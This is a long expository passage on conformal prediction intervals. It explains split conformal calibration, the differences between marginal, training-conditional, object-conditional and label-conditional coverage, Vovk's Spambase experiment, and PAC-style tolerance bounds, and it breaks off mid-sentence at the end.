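# Training-conditional and object-conditional coverage of prediction intervals, and why the second cannot be guaranteed without assumptions

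## Prediction sets and split conformal prediction

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain an outcome nobody has observed yet. For example, a forecaster might put tomorrow's high between 18 and 23 degrees. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drop in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg on a new drug. The range usually comes with a percentage, often 95, for how often ranges built in the same way contain the outcome. A confidence interval, by contrast, is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the average drop over all patients. More data can shrink a confidence interval towards a point, but a prediction interval has to allow for variation between patients, which remains however much data there is.

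### Objects, labels and an unknown distribution

The patient's age, family history and symptoms make up the *object* x, which the doctor knows when making the prediction. The eventual drop in blood pressure is the *label* y. An object together with its label is an *example*. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018) uses these terms, but statisticians more often call objects features (or covariates) and labels responses.

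A prediction method uses labelled examples, the *training data*, to produce a *prediction set* C(x) for any object x. This set contains the labels that the method keeps as plausible. If labels are numbers, C(x) is usually an interval. If they are categories, such as "spam" and "not spam", C(x) may contain one category, several, all or none. The set *covers* the true label of x if it contains that label.

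The usual assumption is that all examples, including the new one, are independent draws from a single probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). Because P is unknown, classical statistical methods rely on assumptions about its shape. The textbook interval for linear regression requires the label to be a linear function of the object plus normal (bell-curve) noise with the same spread for every object. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives this interval for comparison. It has exactly the stated 95 percent coverage if the clinic's data meet these conditions, but that coverage is not guaranteed otherwise.

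A *distribution-free* guarantee makes no such assumption and holds for every P, however skewed or irregular. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) stresses that the guarantees of conformal prediction, the family of methods described below, also hold however poor the fitted model is. They hold at every sample size too, whereas many statistical results hold only as the sample size goes to infinity. Intervals from a poor model still reach 95 percent coverage, but they may be too wide to be useful.

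The basic result does not require independence. It is enough that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one P are exchangeable, and so are names pulled from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example with two quantities that are each 0 or 1. The outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two positions leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. It is not independent, because a 0 in the first position raises the chance of a 1 in the second from 1/2 to 3/4. Drift breaks exchangeability. If a clinic's patients grow older and sicker from year to year, the newest patient is not interchangeable with the earlier ones.

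### The procedure

Split conformal prediction turns any model that outputs a single number into a method that outputs an interval. The allowed miscoverage is α, so α = 0.05 for 95 percent coverage.

1. Set aside n labelled examples as the *calibration set*. Fit a model f on the rest of the training data. It may be a straight line, a neural network or anything else that gives a prediction f(x) for each object.
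2. For each calibration example compute the size of the model's error, Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|.
3. Let k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Sort the n errors and call the k-th smallest q.
4. For a new object x, report the interval C(x) = [f(x) − q, f(x) + q].

Calibration examples are held back from fitting because a flexible model can overfit. Its errors on the training data are then smaller than its errors on new patients, so an interval built from the training errors would be too narrow. The model was not fitted to the calibration examples, so its errors on them are comparable to its errors on new patients.

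When n is small, the rank k can exceed n, in which case there is no k-th smallest error. Barber and colleagues state in a footnote that q is then set to infinity by convention. The interval becomes the whole number line, which certainly covers the label but gives no information about it.

Step 2 also works with other measures of how badly an example fits the model. Dividing each error by an estimate of the noise at that object gives intervals that are wider where labels are more scattered. For categorical labels, one can use the negative of the probability that the model assigns to the label. The choice of measure greatly affects the size of the sets but doesn't affect the guarantee, since the proof uses only the order of the errors.

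Conformal prediction began with Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators in the 1990s. Tibshirani and colleagues date the literature from a 1999 paper; Angelopoulos and colleagues also list one from 1998, by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, which Vovk calls "inductive", in 2002. It needs less computation than the original method, now called full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate label.

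### Why the interval covers

The new patient has object xₙ₊₁ and a label yₙ₊₁ that will be observed later. The model's absolute error for this patient is Rₙ₊₁ = |yₙ₊₁ − f(xₙ₊₁)|. The interval extends a distance q on either side of f(xₙ₊₁), so it covers the label exactly when Rₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

With the fitted model f held fixed, the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, and the same formula gives the error of each, so the n+1 errors are exchangeable too. We assume for now that no two errors are equal, and rank them from smallest to largest. Exactly one error has a given rank, and each is equally likely to be the one. The new error therefore has probability 1/(n+1) of having any given rank.

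It remains to translate "Rₙ₊₁ ≤ q" into a statement about places. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the *other* n errors. If the new error is below q, at most k−1 of the others are smaller than it, so it stands in place k or earlier. If it is above q, at least k of the others are smaller, so it stands in place k+1 or later. The interval covers the label exactly when the new error takes one of the first k places out of n+1. As long as k is at most n, this gives

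P(yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁)) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

This is the *marginal coverage* guarantee. It still holds when some errors are equal. If ties are broken at random, the new error is equally likely to take each place in the order, and any of the first k places still means coverage. Ties can only add cases in which the interval covers the new outcome. Without ties, coverage can exceed the target only because of rounding up, which adds less than 1/(n+1). Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this upper bound to Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*.

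Without the "+1" in the rank, coverage can fall below the target. For a 95 percent interval with 100 calibration errors, the rank would be 95, and a new error falls at or below the 95th smallest with probability 95/101, about 94.1 percent. With the "+1", the rank is k = ⌈95.95⌉ = 96, which raises the probability to 96/101, about 95.05 percent.

The argument requires that the model not depend on the calibration examples, but it assumes nothing about the shape of P or the accuracy of f. An exercise in the book by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how easily one can break this requirement. An analyst has two fitted models, keeps whichever has the smaller average squared error on the calibration set, and then computes q from the same set. The analyst picked the model partly because its calibration errors happened to be small, and the new patient's error played no part in that choice, so the n+1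 errors are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Nineteen patients

Take α = 0.05 and n = 19. Suppose a model for the drop in blood pressure makes these errors on the 19 calibration patients, in mmHg and already sorted:

0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.2, 4.9, 5.3, 6.0, 6.8, 7.7, 9.4

The rank is k = ⌈0.95 × 20⌉ = 19, so q is the largest error, 9.4. The interval runs from 2.6 to 21.4 for a new patient with a predicted drop of 12, and from 10.6 to 29.4 for one with a predicted drop of 20. Every patient's interval has the same width, 18.8. The interval fails only if the new patient's error is the largest of the 20, which has probability 1/20, so the coverage is exactly 95 percent. For 90 percent coverage, k = ⌈0.90 × 20⌉ = 18 and the half-width is 7.7.

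With one fewer patient, n = 18 and the rank is ⌈0.95 × 19⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, one more than the number of errors, so the interval is infinite. The new error is the largest of 19 with probability 1/19, or 5.3 percent, so even an interval as wide as the largest calibration error would miss more than 5 percent of the time. In general, q is finite when (1−α)(n+1) ≤ n, or equivalently n ≥ 1/α − 1. This requires at least 9 calibration examples for 90 percent coverage, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent.

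Above the minimum, coverage moves in a sawtooth as n grows, because k must be a whole number. For α = 0.05 and errors without ties:

| Calibration examples n | Rank k | Half-width q | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | infinite | 100% |
| 19 | 19 | largest error | 95.0% |
| 38 | 38 | largest error | 97.4% |
| 39 | 38 | second largest | 95.0% |
| 100 | 96 | fifth largest | 95.05% |
| 1,000 | 951 | fiftieth largest | 95.005% |

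### Atoms and total variation distance

Two notions from probability theory matter for guarantees stronger than this one. Both concern how much we can learn about P from a finite sample.

An *atom* is a single object value that has positive probability. If the object is a patient's age in whole years, 40 is an atom, since some patients are 40. If it is body weight measured without rounding, there are no atoms, because any exact weight has probability zero, even though a range such as 71 to 72 kilograms has positive probability. A distribution without atoms is called continuous here. Weekly alcohol intake has an atom at zero, for people who don't drink, but may be continuous among everyone else. An atom with probability 0.02 appears about 20 times in 1,000 examples, so the data hold direct evidence about its labels. Any non-atom value fixed in advance has probability zero of appearing in the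 data. Real records are always rounded, so strictly speaking every recorded object is an atom, but an object with a dozen measurements may be so rare that the clinic never sees the same one twice.

*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

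where "sup" can be read as "the largest value". For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the distance is 0.1. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. If an event has probability 0.95 under P, it has probability at least 0.95 − d(P, Q) under Q, so a guarantee carries over from one distribution to a nearby one with a small loss.

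For samples of n independent draws, the distance is at most n times the distance for a single draw. One can generate a draw from P and a draw from Q together so that they differ with probability d(P, Q). Over n such pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most n·d(P, Q). Suppose P and Q agree except on the labels of one kind of patient that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the population. The distance is at most 0.00001 for one example and at most 0.01 for a data set of 1,000. Almost every such data set contains no patient of that kind, so no analysis can reliably tell P from Q.

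### Ninety-five percent of what?

In the rank argument, all 20 patients are random, both the 19 in the calibration set and the new one, so the 95 percent is a probability over drawing all 20 afresh. But the clinic has only one calibration set. Its largest error was 9.4, and every later patient gets an interval with that half-width. A different 19 patients might have given a half-width of 6 or 15.

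The error rate can also depend on who the new patient is. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5 percent error rate that errs for 10 percent of men and no women. He remarks that both groups could object to calling 5 percent the probability of error. A man who asks the doctor how far to trust his interval could be asking about the method in general, about this clinic's 19 patients, or about people like himself. Which of these does the 95 percent refer to?

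## What each kind of coverage averages over

All the possible answers start from the same quantity. Take one set of training data D and one new patient with object x. The interval C(x) no longer varies, and only the patient's label is still random. The probability that the interval covers this label is

c(D, x) = P(yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁) | D, xₙ₊₁ = x)

where the bar means "given". Nobody can compute c(D, x) without knowing the distribution P. But the man's three questions to the doctor are all about c(D, x) or an average of it, and they differ only in what the average runs over.

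### Four guarantees from one function

*Marginal coverage* averages over both the training data and the object. The rank argument guarantees this average:

mean over D and x of c(D, x) ≥ 1−α.

*Training-conditional coverage* keeps the training data fixed and averages over new objects:

mean over x of c(D, x) ≥ 1−α, for the training data D actually drawn.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe training-conditional coverage as the coverage an analyst would find by calibrating once and then testing on infinitely many new examples. The calibration set D can by chance contain unusually easy patients, so Vovk's formal guarantee requires the target coverage only with high probability over D.

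*Object-conditional coverage* keeps the object fixed and averages over training data:

mean over D of c(D, x) ≥ 1−α, for almost every object x.

The strictest version fixes both and averages over neither:

c(D, x) ≥ 1−α, for the training data D actually drawn and almost every object x.

These averages weight each object by how often it occurs and each possible training set by its probability. The new patient is independent of the training data, so fixing one doesn't change the weights for the other.

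"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. If the distribution of the objects has no atoms, the event xₙ₊₁ = x has probability zero, and the usual formula for a conditional probability gives 0/0. Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, remarks that object-conditional coverage is then not well defined. That is true for a single x, but probability theory defines the conditional probability for all objects at once, as a function that is unique except on a set of objects with probability zero. A requirement on almost every x is therefore well defined.

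To see the four quantities side by side, go back to the clinic with 19 calibration patients, whose half-width q is the largest calibration error. Suppose the model's prediction is right on average for everyone. Its errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation 3 mmHg for half of the patients ("steady" responders) and 6 mmHg for the other half ("variable" responders), and a patient's object shows which kind he or she is. The coverage is then:

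| Calibration set | Steady responder | Variable responder | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that gives q = 6 | 95.4% | 68.3% | 81.9% |
| One that gives q = 9.4 | 99.8% | 88.3% | 94.1% |
| One that gives q = 15 | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Average over all calibration sets | 99.5% | 90.5% | 95.0% |

The 95.0 percent in the bottom right corner is marginal coverage. The other entries in the right-hand column are training-conditional, and the other entries in the bottom row are object-conditional. The six remaining entries fix both the calibration set and the kind of patient. They range from 68.3 percent to almost 100 percent, although the method is working exactly as the rank argument says it should. (The bottom row covers all possible half-widths, weighted by their probability, so it is not the average of the three rows above it.)

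Because the rank argument holds the fitted model fixed, it proves slightly more than the fully averaged statement. Split conformal prediction covers at least 1−α for each fitted model, though still on average over calibration sets and new patients.

### Three methods with 90 percent marginal coverage

Neither the training-conditional nor the object-conditional guarantee implies the other. The smallest example has two equally likely training sets, A and B, and two equally likely objects, a younger and an older patient, with a target coverage of 90 percent.

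Suppose the older patient's response is harder to predict and both training sets give about the same half-width:

| | Younger patient | Older patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Training set B | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Average | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The clinic's intervals cover 90 percent of its patients with either training set, so training-conditional coverage meets the target. Object-conditional coverage falls short for the older patient, whose coverage is 80 percent with both training sets. More clinics or repeated calibration would not raise his coverage.

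Now suppose the two patients are equally hard to predict, but training set B happened to contain easy cases and gives intervals that are too narrow:

| | Younger patient | Older patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training set B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Object-conditional coverage is 90 percent for both patients. But if a clinic drew training set B, its intervals will contain the true outcome for only 80 percent of its patients for as long as it keeps using those data.

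Finally, suppose training set A contains mostly younger patients and training set B mostly older ones, so that each model predicts well only for the kind of patient it has seen often:

| | Younger patient | Older patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Training set B | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Average | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Here every row and every column averages 90 percent, so the method meets the target for each training set and for each object. But coverage is 80 percent for an older patient at a clinic with training set A. Only a guarantee conditional on both the training set and the object rules this out.

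### The doctor and the patient

Barber and colleagues use their blood-pressure example to explain why marginal coverage may not be enough. The doctor's statements could be right for 95 percent of all patients and for none of those under 25. If 4 percent of the patients are under 25, she only has to be right for about 99 percent of the others. They argue that a young patient gets no comfort from knowing that someone else's very accurate prediction balances his inaccurate one.

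Marginal coverage can be a reasonable guarantee for a company that supplies the method to hundreds of similar clinics, each of which calibrates it on its own patients. Some clinics will draw poor calibration sets and others good ones, and the company's overall error rate averages over them.

The head of a single clinic has only one calibration set, so she can't rely on an average over many sets and would want training-conditional coverage. If she is responsible only for the clinic's total number of wrong intervals, she may not mind which patients get them.

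The patient does mind, and Barber and colleagues take him to want object-conditional coverage, which no useful distribution-free method can guarantee when the distribution of objects has no atoms. Even object-conditional coverage would not give him all he wants, because their definition still averages over training data. In the example where each training set suits one kind of patient, the older patient has object-conditional coverage of 90 percent only because other clinics' data would have given him higher coverage. He would rather know c(D, x), the coverage with both his doctor's data D and his own object x fixed.

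### Conditioning on the label

One can also fix the outcome. When labels are categories, *label-conditional coverage* requires

P(yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁) | yₙ₊₁ = y) ≥ 1−α for every label y that can occur.

For a method that sorts patients into "ill" and "healthy", label-conditional coverage of 95 percent means that at least 95 percent of the ill get a prediction set containing "ill", and at least 95 percent of the healthy get one containing "healthy". Vovk values it because it controls the equivalents of false negative and false positive rates. The two labels can also have different coverage targets, which is useful in spam filtering, where losing a genuine email does more harm than letting some spam through.

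Object-conditional coverage averages over people with similar features known before the outcome, while label-conditional coverage averages over people with similar outcomes. When a patient gets his prediction, he can check which group of objects he belongs to but not his label, since that is what the doctor is trying to predict.

Suppose 2 percent of patients have a disease and nothing in the records helps predict who has it. A method that always outputs the set {healthy} has 98 percent object-conditional coverage for every object, but its label-conditional coverage is 100 percent for the healthy and zero for the ill. Conversely, a method can have 90 percent coverage for both labels but only 80 percent for older patients, if it covers every younger patient and its error rate is the same for ill and healthy people.

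Many papers call this class-conditional coverage. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) points out that it implies marginal coverage, but not the reverse, and that coverage under the standard method can vary a lot between classes when some are much rarer than others. The usual remedy is to calibrate separately for each class, which requires examples of every class. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that this is not feasible for continuous labels. For example, a clinic is unlikely to see even two drops of exactly 12.3817 mmHg.

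### Vovk's eight notions

Training data, object and label can each be fixed or left random, which gives eight combinations. Vovk draws them as the corners of a cube and names each one by the letters of what it fixes:

| Notion | Fixed | Still random |
|---|---|---|
| U (unconditional, or marginal) | nothing | training data, object, label |
| T | training data | object, label |
| O | object | training data, label |
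| L | label | training data, object |
| TO | training data, object | label |
| TL | training data, label | object |
| OL ("example conditional") | object, label | training data |
| TOL | everything | nothing |

A notion implies another if its letters include all of the other's letters. TO implies T, O and U, for instance, and OL implies O, L and U. The reason is simple: if every number in a collection is at least 1−α, so is every average of them. The implications don't run the other way, because an average can be high when some of the numbers are low. (With Vovk's high-probability version of T, the step down to U loses a little, because a few training sets may fail.)

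Moving towards TOL, which conditions on the training data, the object and the label, gives stronger guarantees, but they soon stop being useful. With all three fixed and a method that isn't randomized, the prediction set either contains the label or doesn't, so the coverage is 0 or 1. A guarantee of at least 95 percent coverage then means never making an error. Vovk (2024) therefore writes in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* that it makes no sense to aim for all three kinds of conditioning at once.

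OL is too strong for most problems with numerical labels. If the noise is normally distributed, every number is a possible label for every object. Almost every number must then belong to the set with probability at least 1−α, so the set has infinite expected length. This is true even when P is known exactly, because OL requires coverage of the rare outcomes that a good prediction interval should leave out.

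TO does not have this defect. A statistician who knew P could achieve it by reporting, for each object, the range that contains the middle 95 percent of its labels. Useful sets can also achieve T and O together in a Bayesian setting, where the statistician starts with a probability distribution over the possible P (Vovk 2024). The guarantee then depends on that starting distribution, so it is not distribution-free.

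The same paper discusses a condition that is not on the cube, in which the training objects and the new object are all fixed and only the labels are random. Ronald Fisher recommended this treatment for regression analyses. The condition implies O, which also averages over the training objects, and TO implies the condition, because TO also fixes the training labels.

### The Spambase experiment

Vovk used Spambase, a public data set of 4,601 messages labelled as email or spam, to test how far standard split conformal prediction falls short of the conditional guarantees. He shuffled the messages and used 2,602 to fit a model, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The model was MART, which adds up many small decision trees and outputs the log-odds that a message is spam. With a target error rate of 5 percent and 999 calibration messages, the rank is exactly 950 out of 1,000, so no rounding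 is needed.

He repeated this with eight random seeds, each of which gave a different split and a different run of MART. A later version of the paper, in the journal *Machine Learning*, extends the experiment to Vovk's first 100 seeds. In both versions he then repeated it with a method that calibrates email and spam separately. The average error rates, in percent, were:

| | Standard, 8 seeds | Standard, 100 seeds | Calibrated by label, 8 seeds | Calibrated by label, 100 seeds |
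|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 5.75 | 5.08 | 5.11 | 4.92 |
| Email | 3.64 | 3.35 | 5.10 | 4.97 |
| Spam | 9.06 | 7.74 | 5.15 | 4.82 |
| Few "$" characters | 6.70 | 5.76 | not given | not given |
| Many "$" characters | 2.86 | 2.96 | not given | not given |

The figures for all messages estimate marginal error because they average over both splits and test messages. Over 100 seeds, the average error is 5.08 percent, close to the method's 5 percent guarantee. The eight-seed figure is higher, at 5.75 percent, because error on those splits was somewhat above average by chance.

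The email and spam rows show label-conditional error. Under standard calibration, the method missed spam more than twice as often as email, and it missed spam more often in each of the first eight runs. Roughly 61 percent of the messages were email, so the overall error rate was closer to the rate for email than to the rate for spam: 0.61 × 3.64 + 0.39 × 9.06 ≈ 5.75.

For the last two rows, Vovk grouped the messages by how often the dollar sign occurs in them, using the cut-off that comes first in two textbook decision trees for these data. Anyone can count dollar signs before knowing whether a message is spam, so this is conditioning on the object. But it fixes only one feature of the object, so each group contains many different messages. Vovk's 2024 paper calls a guarantee for groups like these partial object-conditional validity. The experiment can't show the error rate for a single message,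 because the test set contains only one label for each message.

These two rows also show how different objects and labels are. A message with few dollar signs looks like genuine email. The error rate was high for these messages even though it was low for messages that were genuine email, which Vovk calls somewhat counter-intuitive. This is probably because the messages with few dollar signs include the spam that is hardest to recognise.

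Calibrating by label brought the error rates for the two labels to 5.10 and 5.15 percent, by making more errors on email and fewer on spam. Over the eight seeds, the share of messages that received both labels rose from 0.41 to 1.15 percent, so the sets became slightly less informative. The error rates were nearly equal only on average. In the last of the eight runs, they were 3.86 percent for email and 7.92 percent for spam. Each of these two figures is for a single training set and a single label, so it estimates TL, which calibration by label does not guarantee for each training set.

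The error rate in a single run also gives an estimate of training-conditional error. Under standard calibration, the overall error rate in the first eight runs ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 percent. Some of that spread comes from the test sets, because 1,000 messages give only a rough estimate of an error rate. Over 100 seeds, the standard deviation of the error rate was 1.00 percentage point. Vovk calculates that differences in training-conditional coverage and the limited size of the test sets should each contribute a standard deviation of 0.69 points. Since variances add, the expected total is 0.69 × √2 ≈ 0.98, close to the observed 1.00. So about half of the variance between runs reflects real differences in coverage between draws of the data.

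### What authors mean by "conditional coverage"

Of these notions, only marginal coverage has a fixed name in the literature. Barber and colleagues call object-conditional coverage "conditional coverage", and warn in a footnote that Vovk's conditioning on the training data is very different. Angelopoulos and colleagues call object-conditional coverage "test-conditional". Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses "input-conditional" and treats two cases, "calibration-marginal" and "calibration-conditional", which correspond to O and TO.

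Some papers use "conditional" differently. In *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025), it always refers to the training data and never to the new object. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses "conditional coverage" as an umbrella term that includes training-conditional, group-conditional and class-conditional guarantees.

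Sometimes even the formula is ambiguous. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines conditional coverage as a probability over the label given the object. Taken literally, this definition also fixes the training data, so it describes TO. But the paper writes marginal coverage as a probability over the object and label alone, and explains that this probability also averages over the calibration set. The conditional formula could therefore mean O instead.

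Dewolf's definition is the broadest. Under it, a predictor is conditionally valid if its coverage is at least 1−α given every event of positive probability that involves the object, the label or both. Taken literally, the definition can be met only by a predictor whose probability of error is zero. If errors have positive probability, then "the label lies outside the prediction set" is one of these events, and coverage given that event is zero. The methods Dewolf goes on to study are meant to achieve only coverage within each of a finite number of classes chosen in advance.

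## Coverage given the training data: the guarantee for split conformal prediction

The head of a clinic has one calibration set, and she wants intervals that cover 95 percent of the patients she will see while using it. No method that reports finite intervals can guarantee this for every calibration set she might draw. For any training data D and the intervals a method builds from them, there is a distribution P that produces the examples in D with a total probability of 10 percent and otherwise produces patients whose labels lie outside their intervals. Under P, coverage given D is at most 10 percent. D is a possible but extremely unlikely sample from P (for 19 patients, its probability is at most 10⁻¹⁹).

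The usual solution is to let the guarantee fail for a small share δ of data sets. For every distribution P, the method must satisfy

P(mean over x of c(D, x) ≥ 1−α) ≥ 1−δ

where the outer probability is over the draw of the training data D. This is a *PAC guarantee*, short for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. "Approximately correct" refers to the miscoverage α and "probably" to the 1−δ. With α = δ = 0.05, engineers often call it a 95/95 guarantee: at least 95 percent of clinics that calibrate in this way get intervals that cover at least 95 percent of their patients.

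### Tolerance regions

Statisticians had such guarantees long before conformal prediction. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace them to the "tolerance limits" of Wilks (1941) and Wald (1943). Wilks's problem has labels but no objects. For example, a factory measures the strength of n bolts and wants two limits that contain the strengths of most bolts it will ever make. According to *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes*, his equation gives the sample size at which the smallest and largest observations enclose a desired proportion of any continuous population with a specified probability.

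"Enclose 95 percent" can mean two things, and Vovk takes the names for them from a 1957 textbook by Fraser. An *expectation tolerance region* contains 95 percent of the population on average over samples, while a *PAC-type region* contains at least 95 percent with a stated probability. The range between the weakest and strongest of n bolts contains (n−1)/(n+1) of the population on average, so 39 bolts are enough for an expectation tolerance region. A PAC-type region with a stated probability of 95 percent requires 93.

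Marginal coverage is the first kind of guarantee, extended to problems with objects. Vovk showed in 2012 that split conformal prediction also gives the second kind, at a slightly lower coverage level than the marginal one. He interprets the method as applying Wilks's limits to the model's errors instead of the labels. Once the model is fixed, the size of its error on a patient is a number, like the strength of a bolt, and the threshold q is an upper tolerance limit for that number.

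### The proof

Vovk's results are Propositions 2a and 2b of his paper. He scores examples by how well they fit the model, so a low score means a poor fit. The proof below uses absolute errors, which are large when the fit is poor.

Hold the fitted model f fixed, and let R be the size of its error on a random new patient. The calibration errors R₁, …, Rₙ are independent draws from the distribution of R. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of them, with k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, and the interval misses the label exactly when R > q. Once the calibration set is known, q is a fixed number, so the miscoverage given the training data is

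M = P(R > q | D).

Everything in the calibration set affects M only through this one order statistic.

We can now find the probability that M exceeds a limit E, such as 8 percent. Let r be the smallest value for which P(R > r) ≤ E. Then M exceeds E exactly when q is below r. Because q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration errors, this happens exactly when at least k of them are below r, or equivalently, when at most n−k are r or larger.

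If the distribution of errors is continuous, each calibration error has probability exactly E of being r or larger, independently of the others. The number of such errors is therefore distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability E. Writing Bin(n, E) for that number, we have

P(M > E) = P(Bin(n, E) ≤ n−k).

If errors can be tied, the probability that an error is r or larger may exceed E. The right-hand side is still an upper bound, because a coin that lands heads more often is less likely to give so few heads. So the miscoverage is at most E with probability at least 1−δ if the binomial probability is at most δ, which is Proposition 2b. For continuous errors, this condition is also necessary.

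Proposition 2a replaces the binomial probability with a simple formula. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of heads in n tosses falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Since n−k is at most αn, the event in Proposition 2b requires a share of heads of at most α, which is E−α below the expected share. For E > α, this gives

P(M > E) ≤ e^(−2n(E−α)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for E gives Vovk's bound. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set,

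M ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The 2018 text of the paper misprints E as ε (Vovk's symbol for α) in the last formula of Proposition 2a. As printed, the formula implies that the standard method reaches its full target coverage of 1−α with any chosen probability, but it does so for only about half of all large calibration sets. Vovk's August 2024 revision has the correct formula and presents the two propositions as Theorem 1(a) and Corollary 1(a).

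The revision also adds a warning about ties. A "smoothed" version of the method breaks ties at random, which makes its marginal coverage exactly 1−α. But if every example has the same score, this version covers everyone with probability 1−α and otherwise no one, so its coverage in a single clinic can be zero. The ordinary method reports every label when all scores are tied.

### The exact law of coverage

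For continuous errors, we can find the whole distribution of coverage. Let F(r) = P(R ≤ r), so the coverage given the calibration set is F(q). The values F(R₁), …, F(Rₙ) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. Because F preserves order, F(q) is the k-th smallest of these n values.

For the k-th smallest to lie at u, k−1 of the numbers must lie below u and n−k above it. The probability density of the coverage at u is therefore proportional to

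u^(k−1) (1−u)^(n−k).

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1), the same marginal coverage as in the rank argument. If (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number, its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with ties, coverage is at least as likely to reach any given level as it would be under this Beta distribution.

The Beta law and Proposition 2b are two forms of the same result. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers is below 1−E exactly when at most n−k of them are 1−E or larger, and the count of numbers that are 1−E or larger is binomial.

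In the clinic with 19 patients, q is the largest error and coverage follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution, so the probability that coverage is below u is u¹⁹. For u = 0.95 this is 0.377, so more than a third of such clinics get intervals that cover less than 95 percent of their patients. The clinic whose largest error was 9.4 mmHg is one of them, with coverage of 94.1 percent.

### A calibration set of 999

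Vovk illustrates his bounds with α = 0.05 and n = 999, the numbers from his spam experiment. The rank is k = 950, so q is the 50th largest error and coverage follows Beta(950, 50). This distribution has mean 95 percent and standard deviation √(0.05 × 0.95/1001), or 0.69 percentage points.

With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound is 0.05 + √(2.996/1998) = 0.0887. So with probability at least 95 percent, the intervals miss at most 8.9 percent of future examples. The Beta law gives a limit of 6.2 percent with the same probability. Hoeffding's bound is loose because it allows for the largest possible variance of a coin toss, 0.25, while a coin that lands heads 5 percent of the time has a variance of 0.0475.

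Neither limit is 5 percent. A true 95/95 guarantee requires a rank higher than 950. By Proposition 2b, we need the smallest k for which P(Bin(999, 0.05) ≤ 999−k) is at most 0.05. That probability is about 0.061 for k = 960 and 0.044 for k = 961, so we use k = 961, and q becomes the 39th largest error instead of the 50th.

The guarantee also follows from Hoeffding's bound. Bian and Barber explain that running the method at the stricter level α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) suffices. Here α′ is 0.0113 and the rank is 989. The table compares the three choices. The last column assumes that the model's errors are normally distributed.

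| Threshold | Rank k | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% | Typical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 950 | 95.0% | 48% | 1.00 |
| 95/95 by the exact law | 961 | 96.1% | 4.4% | 1.05 |
| 95/95 by Hoeffding's bound | 989 | 98.9% | below one in a billion | 1.30 |

The exact version makes the intervals about 5 percent wider. The increase depends on how quickly large errors become rare, and is about 8 percent if the size of the errors follows an exponential distribution, which has heavier tails. With Hoeffding's bound the intervals are 30 percent wider, and most of that extra width is unnecessary. The simple formula shows how the limit changes with n and δ, but software can compute the binomial probability directly, so there is little reason to calibrate with Hoeffding's bound.

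The same calculations for other sample sizes, again with α = δ = 0.05, give:

| Calibration examples n | Chance that standard coverage is below 95% | Limit on miscoverage, exact | Limit on miscoverage, Hoeffding | Threshold for 95/95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 38% | 14.6% | 33.1% | none |
| 59 | 43% | 10.3% | 20.9% | largest error |
| 999 | 48% | 6.2% | 8.9% | 39th largest |
| 9,999 | 49% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 464th largest |

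With more data, the chance that the standard method's coverage is below 95 percent rises towards one half, because the distribution of coverage becomes more symmetric around its mean. But the size of the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

### Why 95/95 needs 59 patients

The widest finite interval that the method can report uses the largest calibration error. Coverage is then below 1−α only if all n errors fall below the value that a share α of all errors exceed, which has probability (1−α)ⁿ. A PAC guarantee with finite intervals therefore requires

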